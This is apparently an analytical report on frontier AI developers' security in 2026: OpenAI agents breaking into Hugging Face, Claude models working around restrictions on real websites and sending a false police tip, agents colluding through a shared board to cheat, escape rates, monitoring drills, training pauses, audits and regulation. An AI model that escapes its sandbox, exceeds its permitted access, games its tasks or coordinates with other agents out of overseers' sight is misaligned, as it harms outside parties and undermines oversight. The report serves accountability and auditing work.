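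The isolation covers only the research stage. Before releasing a model, OpenAI lets employees use it for real work, where it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. The company calls this a major change in risk and requires a safety review first. Such reviews can miss problems. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and added new tests and monitoring before restoring it. A developer with an excellent sandbox could therefore still give a dangerous model access to the company's source code a few weeks later.

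### Other developers and the missing escape rates

OpenAI shares this problem with other developers. Anthropic had found three incidents involving Claude models by August and said it had no evidence that the models were pursuing their own goals, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026). Green also mentions a case in which Google's Gemini attacked some websites.

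In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed more cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, including some sites run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. The company called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

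Anthropic's disclosed cases did less damage than the break-in at Hugging Face, but they raise a similar question about least privilege. A test that needs a website can often use a copy, which would prevent a model from filing a real police report. The two-month delay is also close to OpenAI's 54 days, so slow detection is probably not limited to one company.

To compare developers properly, we would need each one's escape rate, the share of runs in which a model gets past its barriers or tries to. No developer's published figures allow that yet. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* includes a headline about 19 instances in which the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had tried attacks. Nineteen attempts would be much more alarming in 50 runs than in a million.

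After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It reported that adding the instructions and surrounding software that its products use could reduce that tendency more than a hundredfold. That ratio is hard to use without the starting rate. If, for illustration, 5% of agents misbehaved without those additions and 0.05% with them, about five would still misbehave in a run with 10,000 agents, the number OpenAI used on one famous mathematical problem. Even a few could matter, because in July one agent's discovery helped many others through a shared message board.

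The escape rate also depends on the tasks. Agents were more likely to join the message board when they had a harder problem and more time to reason. A developer could report a very low rate by testing on easy tasks, just as it could report a low attack success rate by replaying old attacks.

### How an outsider could check the repairs

OpenAI's repairs are well documented, and the company has tested some of them itself. An outsider with access to the research environment could verify most of the repairs without learning how the models work.

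| Repair | What to ask for | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Offline training | A map of every service a sandbox can reach, and every service those can reach in turn | Any chain that ends at the internet |
| Isolation between tasks | Two runs that the auditor picks, each with a harmless test file | One run can read or change the other's file |
| Compulsory monitoring | A planted agent that breaks a rule harmlessly, in a run the auditor picks | No alert within 30 minutes |
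| The 35-second halt | An unannounced drill, repeated with Control Room switched off | Output continues after the limit |
| The 30-minute pause rule | A log of severe alerts, with the time of each alert, decision and stop | Runs that continued without proof of a false alarm |
| Attacks by OpenAI's own models | The number of attempts, the computing power used and the layers that failed | A path through every layer that stayed open after its discovery |

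The most useful drill would measure the time from the planted violation until the model stops producing output. A developer that times only the last step can report 35 seconds even if its staff took hours to read the alert. The auditor should also schedule at least one drill on a weekend, since that is when the agents moved through Hugging Face's clusters.

An auditor can also ask for the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that this should ideally amount to a safety case. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration, so an auditor shouldn't expect the standard that aviation has reached. But a run with no structured safety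 documentation would fall short of OpenAI's own proposal.

People without access can check some of the record against outside evidence. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study. Outside investigators keep finding traces of AI agents on public websites, according to Green. A reporter or regulator can compare the dates of those traces with the incidents a developer has disclosed. If a trace has no matching disclosure, they can ask the developer whether it missed the incident or decided not to publish it.

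## Testing whether capability comes before security

Claim 6 is that security can delay or stop a release. Critics suspect that it rarely does, because new abilities bring in customers and security mostly doesn't. That could be true even of a company full of careful people, so it makes sense to examine the incentives before questioning anyone's motives.

### Why a market can produce too little security

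In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. In *The Threat*, he states the general rule: "when Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure, things break." The 2001 paper opens with the example of fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer, who found it almost impossible to meet, and the banks became careless until fraud overwhelmed them. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

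Suppose an AI developer could spend $10 million on a repair that would prevent a breach with a 10% chance of happening. The breach would cost $200 million in total, $40 million of it to the developer and the rest to customers and outsiders. The repair saves $20 million on average, so it is worth making. But it saves the developer only $4 million, so a manager who looks only at the company's own accounts will turn it down. Hugging Face was in the position of these outsiders when it had to clean up after a test it had no part in.

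Buyers could correct this by paying more for secure products, if they could recognise them. In an example Anderson borrows from the economist George Akerlof, a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so buyers learn that every car on offer is bad, and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, customers who can't tell a well-isolated agent from a carelessly connected one won't pay extra for isolation. Outside benchmarks now give buyers some idea of how well a model resists attack, but buyers still have almost no way to compare two companies' research environments.

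Companies also have reason to ship early. Software often becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers find it expensive to switch, so the first company to gain users may keep them. Anderson thinks this makes "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" a rational policy in many markets. Software companies also need outside programmers to build on their products, and compulsory security makes that harder. Security can get in the way of an agent's work too, as it did with the tasks that CaMeL left unfinished.

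The argument doesn't fit frontier developers perfectly. Anderson was writing about operating systems, and a business that sends text to a hosted model can probably change supplier more easily than it could have abandoned Windows. Developers also suffer some of the consequences of the harm they cause. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI faced inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. The theory also predicts only pressure to neglect security, so judging whether a particular company gave in to that pressure requires evidence.

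### What a change of priority looked like at Microsoft

In January 2002, Bill Gates told employees that trustworthy computing was now Microsoft's highest priority. The company's email, web server and database software had been plagued by flaws for years, and researchers had found a major vulnerability in Windows XP within months of its release.

The following month, according to a timeline by eWeek, Microsoft pulled more than 70 development teams off their projects for security training. About 8,500 engineers stopped writing new code and reviewed millions of lines of existing Windows code. In an email quoted in InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*, Gates later told customers that Microsoft had expected the halt to last 30 days but that it took nearly twice as long. The halt cost more than $100 million. Fisher (2002) pointed out in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions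 on Security* that Microsoft could afford this, since it had just reported a quarterly profit of more than $1.5 billion.

Microsoft delayed its .Net Server family and a test version of its SQL Server database because the review wasn't finished, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Puts Meat Behind Security Push*. The company also required every new developer to take security training within 30 days of joining, and committed to shipping the delayed server software with the strictest security settings on by default.

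The halt didn't make that software secure by design. Redmond Channel Partner's *Managing Expectations on Trustworthy Computing* (2003) noted that the halt came two years into development, so engineers were reviewing code written before security was a priority. By then Microsoft had spent $200 million. The longer-term changes probably mattered more. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) recounts that the company began releasing security updates on a regular monthly schedule in 2003 and published its development process, the Security Development Lifecycle, in 2008. Twelve years after the memo, Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014) credited Microsoft with reducing vulnerabilities in its operating systems and helping to change how other companies write software.

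Microsoft changed its priorities only after years of harm, so a late start doesn't prove that a company's change is insincere. Microsoft's change was believable because outsiders could see it ship important products late, let the security work overrun its schedule, and keep its new habits after the crisis.

### Signs that capability came first

The number of days allowed for testing before a release can be misleading. More days of the same tests would not have caught the failures that OpenAI found in its long-running model only once staff were using it. It is more useful to know what a company learned in the weeks before a launch and whether the people approving the launch heard about it.

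GPT-5.6 is a good example. The Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* reports that OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July 2026, after an earlier, narrower release. Four days before the public launch, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory, the package service in its research environment. Two days after the launch, agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved.

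OpenAI can fairly answer that the public version had safeguards that were off during the test, and that the staff handling the takeover thought they were dealing with a compromised server. But a launch reviewer who knew about the takeover would have had good reason to ask which models were behind it. If no reviewer knew, the security concerns it raised could not have affected the launch decision.

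Changes to a company's commitments shortly before a launch are another warning sign. Eight days before Anthropic first had to apply its ASL-3 standard, it narrowed the list of thieves that the standard covers. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 as Astra approached release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI explained that much of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. That is plausible, and a rewrite can make rules stricter. To find out whether this one loosened them, a judge can apply both versions to the evidence OpenAI had about Astra in August and check whether the new one allows anything the old one forbade.

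Former staff have made more direct accusations. In October 2026, NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reported that Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had all worked on safety or alignment, accused OpenAI of firing them on pretexts. They believe the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In a later interview with Roose and Newton (2026), *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*, he and Balesni said they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

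OpenAI denies this. It told NPR that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond contact with an outside evaluator. Korbak says he received no details and nothing in writing. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's inbox. She says she had once needed access to it for work and couldn't get the IT department to disconnect it. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if the three are right, the dispute is about contact with outsiders, not a launch that went ahead against advice, so it bears on claim 6 only indirectly. It would matter more if colleagues are now afraid to object, as the three warn.

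Axios reported that several senior safety staff had left OpenAI by August, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. These departures are hard to interpret without knowing the reasons. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an anonymous OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company, and that OpenAI did not by default monitor the system on which it evaluated models. OpenAI already had monitors and used them elsewhere, so leaving them off evaluations was a decision about where to put its effort.

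### Staff and spending

Figures on security staff would be good evidence if developers published them with a total for comparison. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April 2026. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This is the closest parallel to Microsoft's halt, because Anthropic took people off feature work and made their return depend on the state of the security work.

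Anthropic's effort was much smaller than Microsoft's in absolute numbers. Its relative size depends on how many product engineers Anthropic has. The 150 it moved would be 30% of 500 engineers, but only 5% of 3,000. Anyone judging the company would also want to know which features shipped late because those engineers were busy.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. This figure should be read with similar care, because it is a share of the monitored work, not of the company's total computing. If OpenAI monitored work that made up a tenth of its total, for example, the monitoring would add about 2%. The extra computing is still substantial for the teams that have to provide it.

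### What came before each pause

The developers' best answer to the critics is that they have stopped work several times in 2026, at real cost. The table shows what happened before each decision to stop.

| Decision | What came first | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps Claude Mythos from the public, April | It finds that the model can discover and exploit old flaws in widely used software | Before |
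| Anthropic moves engineers to security, from April | Its code leak and an internal incident with Mythos, at about the same time | Unclear |
| Anthropic stops all its cybersecurity evaluations, 23 July | Its own review finds that models may have reached the internet | After |
| OpenAI pauses training for two weeks, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in and a warning about Astra's abilities | After |
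| OpenAI slows the release of Astra, August | It can't rule out that Astra is dangerously good at hacking | Before any known harm by Astra |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | An agent in training reaches the internet | After a failure that did little damage |
| Anthropic suspends live internet access in its evaluations, October | Claude takes unintended actions on real websites | After |

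The August pause covered reinforcement learning on the models that OpenAI planned to release next. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and kept many other research jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. It acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI took these steps after the break-in, so they are better evidence that it can pause work in response to harm than that it can do so for security concerns alone.

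Even then, OpenAI took days to shut everything down. The company says it restricted the riskiest research runs immediately after the incident. But *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) found that after confirming its models' involvement on 20 July, the company took until 23 July to shut down the research models and until 25 July to stop training and inference. On 29 July, OpenAI found one last version still running.

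The September pause is more encouraging. OpenAI's safety case for the training run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and the escape on 20 September proved that assumption false. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked the repair and attacked the system again, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). When it resumed on 1 October, OpenAI had stopped its most valuable work for 11 days because an assumption had failed, even though no disaster had occurred.

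Public pressure may have helped. OpenAI announced the pause only hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. Still, an outsider can check the written assumption, and the August pause had nothing comparable.

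Anthropic reacted quickly once it looked for incidents. It began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI went public about Hugging Face, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. But the earliest incidents it found were from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. In mid-August the company still argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, but by 1 September Axios was reporting that it had paused some training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes the October suspension of live web access, which also came only after Claude had acted on real websites.

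Delayed and restricted releases are more direct evidence for claim 6 than paused training. The clearest case is Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos after seeing that it had a dangerous ability, before anyone had misused it. The danger was to other people's software, and being known for a model too powerful to release can be good publicity, but the decision still cost Anthropic sales.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is close to the best evidence a developer could offer that it puts security before capability. OpenAI wrote the threshold in advance, tested the model, decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached the threshold, and slowed the release. It has since released Astra, but it rewrote the framework in the meantime, which weakens the evidence unless the new text is at least as strict as the old one.

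A delay prompted by a government isn't evidence either way about whether a developer puts capability before security. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after government officials raised concerns. Both cases show instead that a government can delay a release.

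The record clearly shows that a serious incident can stop work at both companies. The evidence that security concerns can change a decision before anything goes wrong comes mostly from Mythos and Astra. Those two cases are enough to reject the strongest version of the charge, that capability always comes before security. But they don't show that security routinely comes first, because both involved new hacking abilities too dramatic for any company to ignore. An ordinary launch with an ordinary unrepaired weakness would be a better test.

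### The letter about competitive pressure

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that would let the world deliberately slow AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

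The signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers can each launch now or spend three months on security first. If both wait, each scores 3. If both launch now, each scores 2. If only one launches now, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each developer does better by launching now, whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so both launch and end up worse off than if they had both waited.

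This is Anderson's argument from inside the industry, and it deserves weight because the signatories know the pressure first-hand and gain little by exaggerating it to customers. Some of them also decide when their own companies launch, so for them the letter is partly an admission and partly an excuse. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which probably made it harder to delay launches.

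The excuse applies to expensive measures, such as holding back a finished model for months, but not to easy ones, such as using separate passwords for each test or responding properly to an alert.

Another test is what companies do when a government proposes common rules. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, said on X that OpenAI was among the companies whose lobbying weakened the act. He says the earlier version would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. Bores has an interest in defending his bill, but if he is right, OpenAI helped remove a rule that would have applied to its rivals too.

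### Rogue agents and the people who decided

Nguyen and colleagues object to the way companies, reporters and even investigators describe these incidents. When people hear that an agent "went rogue", they argue, they naturally ask why the model behaved that way, which only the company's engineers can answer. Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to start with what managers decided. Like Green, they classify the break-in as a conventional failure of safeguards, and they stress the decision to restart the evaluations on 7 July.

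But Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the incident, calls relying on securing test environments a "losing battle" in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. She says agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if they are still motivated to cheat. She wants developers to stop training models with that motivation. The September escape supports her view, since OpenAI had just strengthened the environment that was breached.

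On claim 6, the critics have the stronger argument. Cotra may well be right that no sandbox will hold for long, but somebody at OpenAI decided to restart the tests, and a model's motives don't explain that decision. But the critics go too far when they write that nothing suggests the agents were beyond control. They also treat the three dismissals as punishment for raising alarms, which OpenAI disputes.

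The outside investigation can't establish who decided what. METR and Redwood's researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on what agents did between 7 and 13 July. The decisions not to act in May and June fell outside that period, and the investigators did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own inquiry had worked.

### Records that would settle it

The evidence that would decide claim 6 is probably already in the developers' files. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Each launch should therefore have left a recommendation and an answer. An investigator, or a customer large enough to insist, should ask for four kinds of record:

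- **Launch reviews, including dissent.** These should show who attended, what they knew about open security problems, who objected and what happened next. For GPT-5.6, the review would show whether anyone mentioned the Artifactory takeover. A file without a single objection could mean that nobody had doubts or that nobody dared to write them down, so the investigator should also interview some of the staff in private.
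- **Risk exceptions.** When a team skips a control, somebody should sign for it, give a reason and set an expiry date. OpenAI's decision to run dangerous evaluations without monitors should have produced one. If there is no signature, the company may never have weighed the risk at all.
- **A release calendar.** It should list the planned and actual date of every launch over at least two years, with the reason for each change. The investigator needs the launches that went ahead despite a security objection as well as the ones that slipped, because a company asked for examples will pick the delays.
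- **Security's share of staff and computing.** One year's figure is hard to judge, but a series shows whether a company's priorities lasted. If the share jumped in August 2026 and is back to its old level a year later, the company was reacting to bad news. Microsoft was still building on its 2002 effort six years later.

The Federal Trade Commission and the state attorneys general can demand such documents in their inquiries into OpenAI. An ordinary buyer can't, but could reasonably ask to see the release calendar and the staff shares under a confidentiality agreement, since neither would help an attacker.

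## Deciding how far to trust audits, certificates and legal filings

Most buyers will never see a developer's launch reviews or risk exceptions, so they have to rely on outsiders who have seen some of the company's records and on documents the company must legally file. The value of either depends mainly on who chose the scope, what the checker saw and what they were free to publish.

### What a certificate covers

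A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers how the controls were designed on one date. A Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. For example, the auditor might pick 25 employees who left during that period and check whether the company closed each person's accounts on time.

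ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Auditors check that a company has a working process for finding risks, giving each one an owner, choosing controls and reviewing the results. The company must also explain which of the standard's 93 reference controls it leaves out. ISO 42001 applies the same approach to managing AI and adds assessments of how an AI system affects people.

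| | Who chooses the scope | What the auditor sees | What outsiders get | Claims it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The company, which describes the system under review | Samples of records over several months | The full report, usually under a confidentiality agreement | 3 (data, code and suppliers), and basic access controls for 4 (weights) |
| ISO 27001 | The company, which draws the boundary | Policies, risk records, interviews and samples | A certificate that states the scope | 3, and 4 against ordinary attackers |
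| ISO 42001 | The company | AI policies, risk assessments and impact assessments | A certificate that states the scope | 3, for records about training data |

An agent that is open to prompt injection can pass all three, because none of them sets a maximum attack success rate. If an attacker tricked the purchasing agent into approving payments, a SOC 2 auditor would check that each approval came from an authorised account and that the logs were complete. Both checks would pass, because the agent was authorised and the logs recorded what it did. An ISO 42001 auditor might find prompt injection in the company's risk records, with a named owner and a signed decision to accept the risk. That would be evidence of a working process, but the agent would be just as easy to fool.

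A certificate's scope is the part most worth reading. A certificate that covers only the service customers use is no evidence about the computers on which the developer trains its models. In a SOC 2 report, the exceptions, which are the samples in which a control failed, are also worth reading. A report that lists a few exceptions and the dates they were fixed may be better evidence than one with no exceptions and a narrow scope.

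### What the law makes developers show

Three sets of rules and one voluntary agreement now ask frontier developers for something on security.

| | What the company must do | What it must show, and to whom | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) | Name the attackers it plans to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing, and protect its models accordingly | A report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and notice of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days; the public gets a summary at most | Covered during development if the model is meant for the European market, otherwise doubtful |
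| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework, including how it secures unreleased weights, and follow it | The framework to the public, and critical incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days | Covered, with regular risk summaries to the same office |
| New York's RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Incidents to the state within 72 hours | Should be covered in the same way |
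| White House accord (September 2026) | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | Access for the auditor | Depends on minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 |

The EU code comes closest to claim 4, because it requires developers that sign it to name a class of attacker. Those that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The code's requirement to plan for insiders is in some tension with Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which excludes sophisticated insiders. However, the code doesn't specify how skilled an insider a developer must be able to stop.

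The code is weaker on purely internal models. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A company that trained a model only to speed up its own research, and never sold it, might have no obligations to the AI Office.

California is clearer about internal use, but it sets no minimum level of security. A developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so a vague framework is legally safer than a precise one. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for these companies. The law also defines a critical incident narrowly. A developer must report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so the state might never learn that a spy had copied a model. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in met this definition.

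*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) rates information security as fully included in the EU code and in both state laws, but misuse and unintended behaviour as only partly included in the state laws. These ratings show which topics the rules cover, so a topic can count as fully included even if the rule asks only for a description.

The accord is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) lists its deadlines and the six companies that had agreed to them: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the one for the minimum standards, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has decided what to audit against. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as a partnership with "independent external auditors or evaluators".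 Anyone can call themselves an evaluator, so this wording gives a company wide choice in whom it hires.

A filing under any of these rules is normally *documented* evidence. It can become stronger evidence if a regulator checks it, and a false statement in a filing carries legal risk that one in a blog post might not.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can give.

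| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost | Feasible (as of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Glaring gaps between policies and documents, basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to model internals, incident history, decision records and staff | Sloppiness, cherry-picked test results, basic security failures | Anything outside the samples, secret systems, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
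| AAL-3 | Several years; every system and all relevant staff and messages | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Collusion, compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

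The dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment soon, and the costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues place current best practice at AAL-1. In their survey of the field at the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the same access as any customer, and assessments rarely covered how a company makes decisions. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

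Brundage and colleagues' most useful idea for judging a developer is the "abstraction error", in which an audit is right about what it examined but wrong about the company. An auditor who tested GPT-5.6's public safeguards in early July 2026 could have correctly reported that they were on, while OpenAI was running the same model without them in the evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. An audit can also go out of date when the company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

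Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain from more auditing. They acknowledge that their own field has conflicts of interest, since an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may worry about losing future work, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. They want the field to find other ways of paying auditors before it grows much larger.

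### Who can make a company comply

An audit at any of these levels can find a failure without being able to make the company fix it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, concentrate on that second problem. They studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and describe four approaches for AI:

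- **Government-enforced standards.** A new law would let a federal institute inspect developers of high-risk models, try to break into their systems, and fine or suspend them.
- **Authorisation for federal use.** Only developers that pass an outside assessment could sell to the government.
- **Industry certification.** An industry group would set the standards, list certified companies publicly and expel those that fail.
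- **Self-regulation with government help.** Companies would choose their own practices, and agencies would share intelligence and testers.

Mitch and colleagues expect enforced standards to provide the most security and self-regulation the least. They think enforced standards, which are also the most expensive for companies, have the best chance of producing defences against other states. These ratings are expert judgements, and a government that considers the risks modest could reasonably choose a lighter approach.

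The present rules fall between these models. California can fine developers that break their own frameworks, but SB 53 doesn't provide for routine inspections, so somebody has to discover the violation first. The accord brings in auditors, but the companies' promises are voluntary, so a deep audit might find a weakness that nobody can order the company to repair. Combining the two approaches would require something like an AAL-2 audit, with a report to an agency that can act on it.

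### Six days at OpenAI

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in shows how much the terms of access can affect a finding. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes those terms in unusual detail. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, because OpenAI twice invited them back.

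OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the team, including one that OpenAI had asked for. None of the questions covered OpenAI's safeguards. The team could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems or query the main model, which OpenAI had locked away.

On the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, it received a much fuller set of 1,196, some of which it already had. The team had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in the agents' plans, but learned on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the cheating. A report written after only two visits could have misdescribed how the agents worked together.

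OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version. METR was able to state that, apart from redactions it described, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. It took no payment, but it spent about $400,000 of free computing credits on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that did much of the reading and was also one of the models under investigation.

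METR also acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and its openness about the problem makes them more credible. Still, an unpaid assessor can depend on a developer's goodwill almost as much as a paid one. The inquiry provides outside verification of what the agents did, which bears on claim 5 (containment), but it can't settle much else.

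### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, both companies promised longer and deeper access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this access on the grounds that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The arrangements that followed differ a good deal.

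| Assessor | Scope | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's own risk assessments | Six staff with employee-like access to internal tools | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, records and employees | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
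| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitors later | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models for six weeks from early December | Redactions, and no results on models used only internally |
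| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | The internals of models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's own access as "not comparable" to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could deter the people an investigator most needs to hear from.

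OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen their access over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible assessors but argues that it has fallen short of Altman's promise. That seems right. He also doubts that Goodfire's work differs much from a contractor's, since its main audience is OpenAI.

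Some of the terms are better than the criticism suggests. Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which can tell a reader a lot. It also gives its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

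Anthropic's arrangement is broader, and METR has already published findings that were awkward for the company. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the speed-up exceeded that factor, a difference that only someone who could compare the two versions could have caught. It also reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

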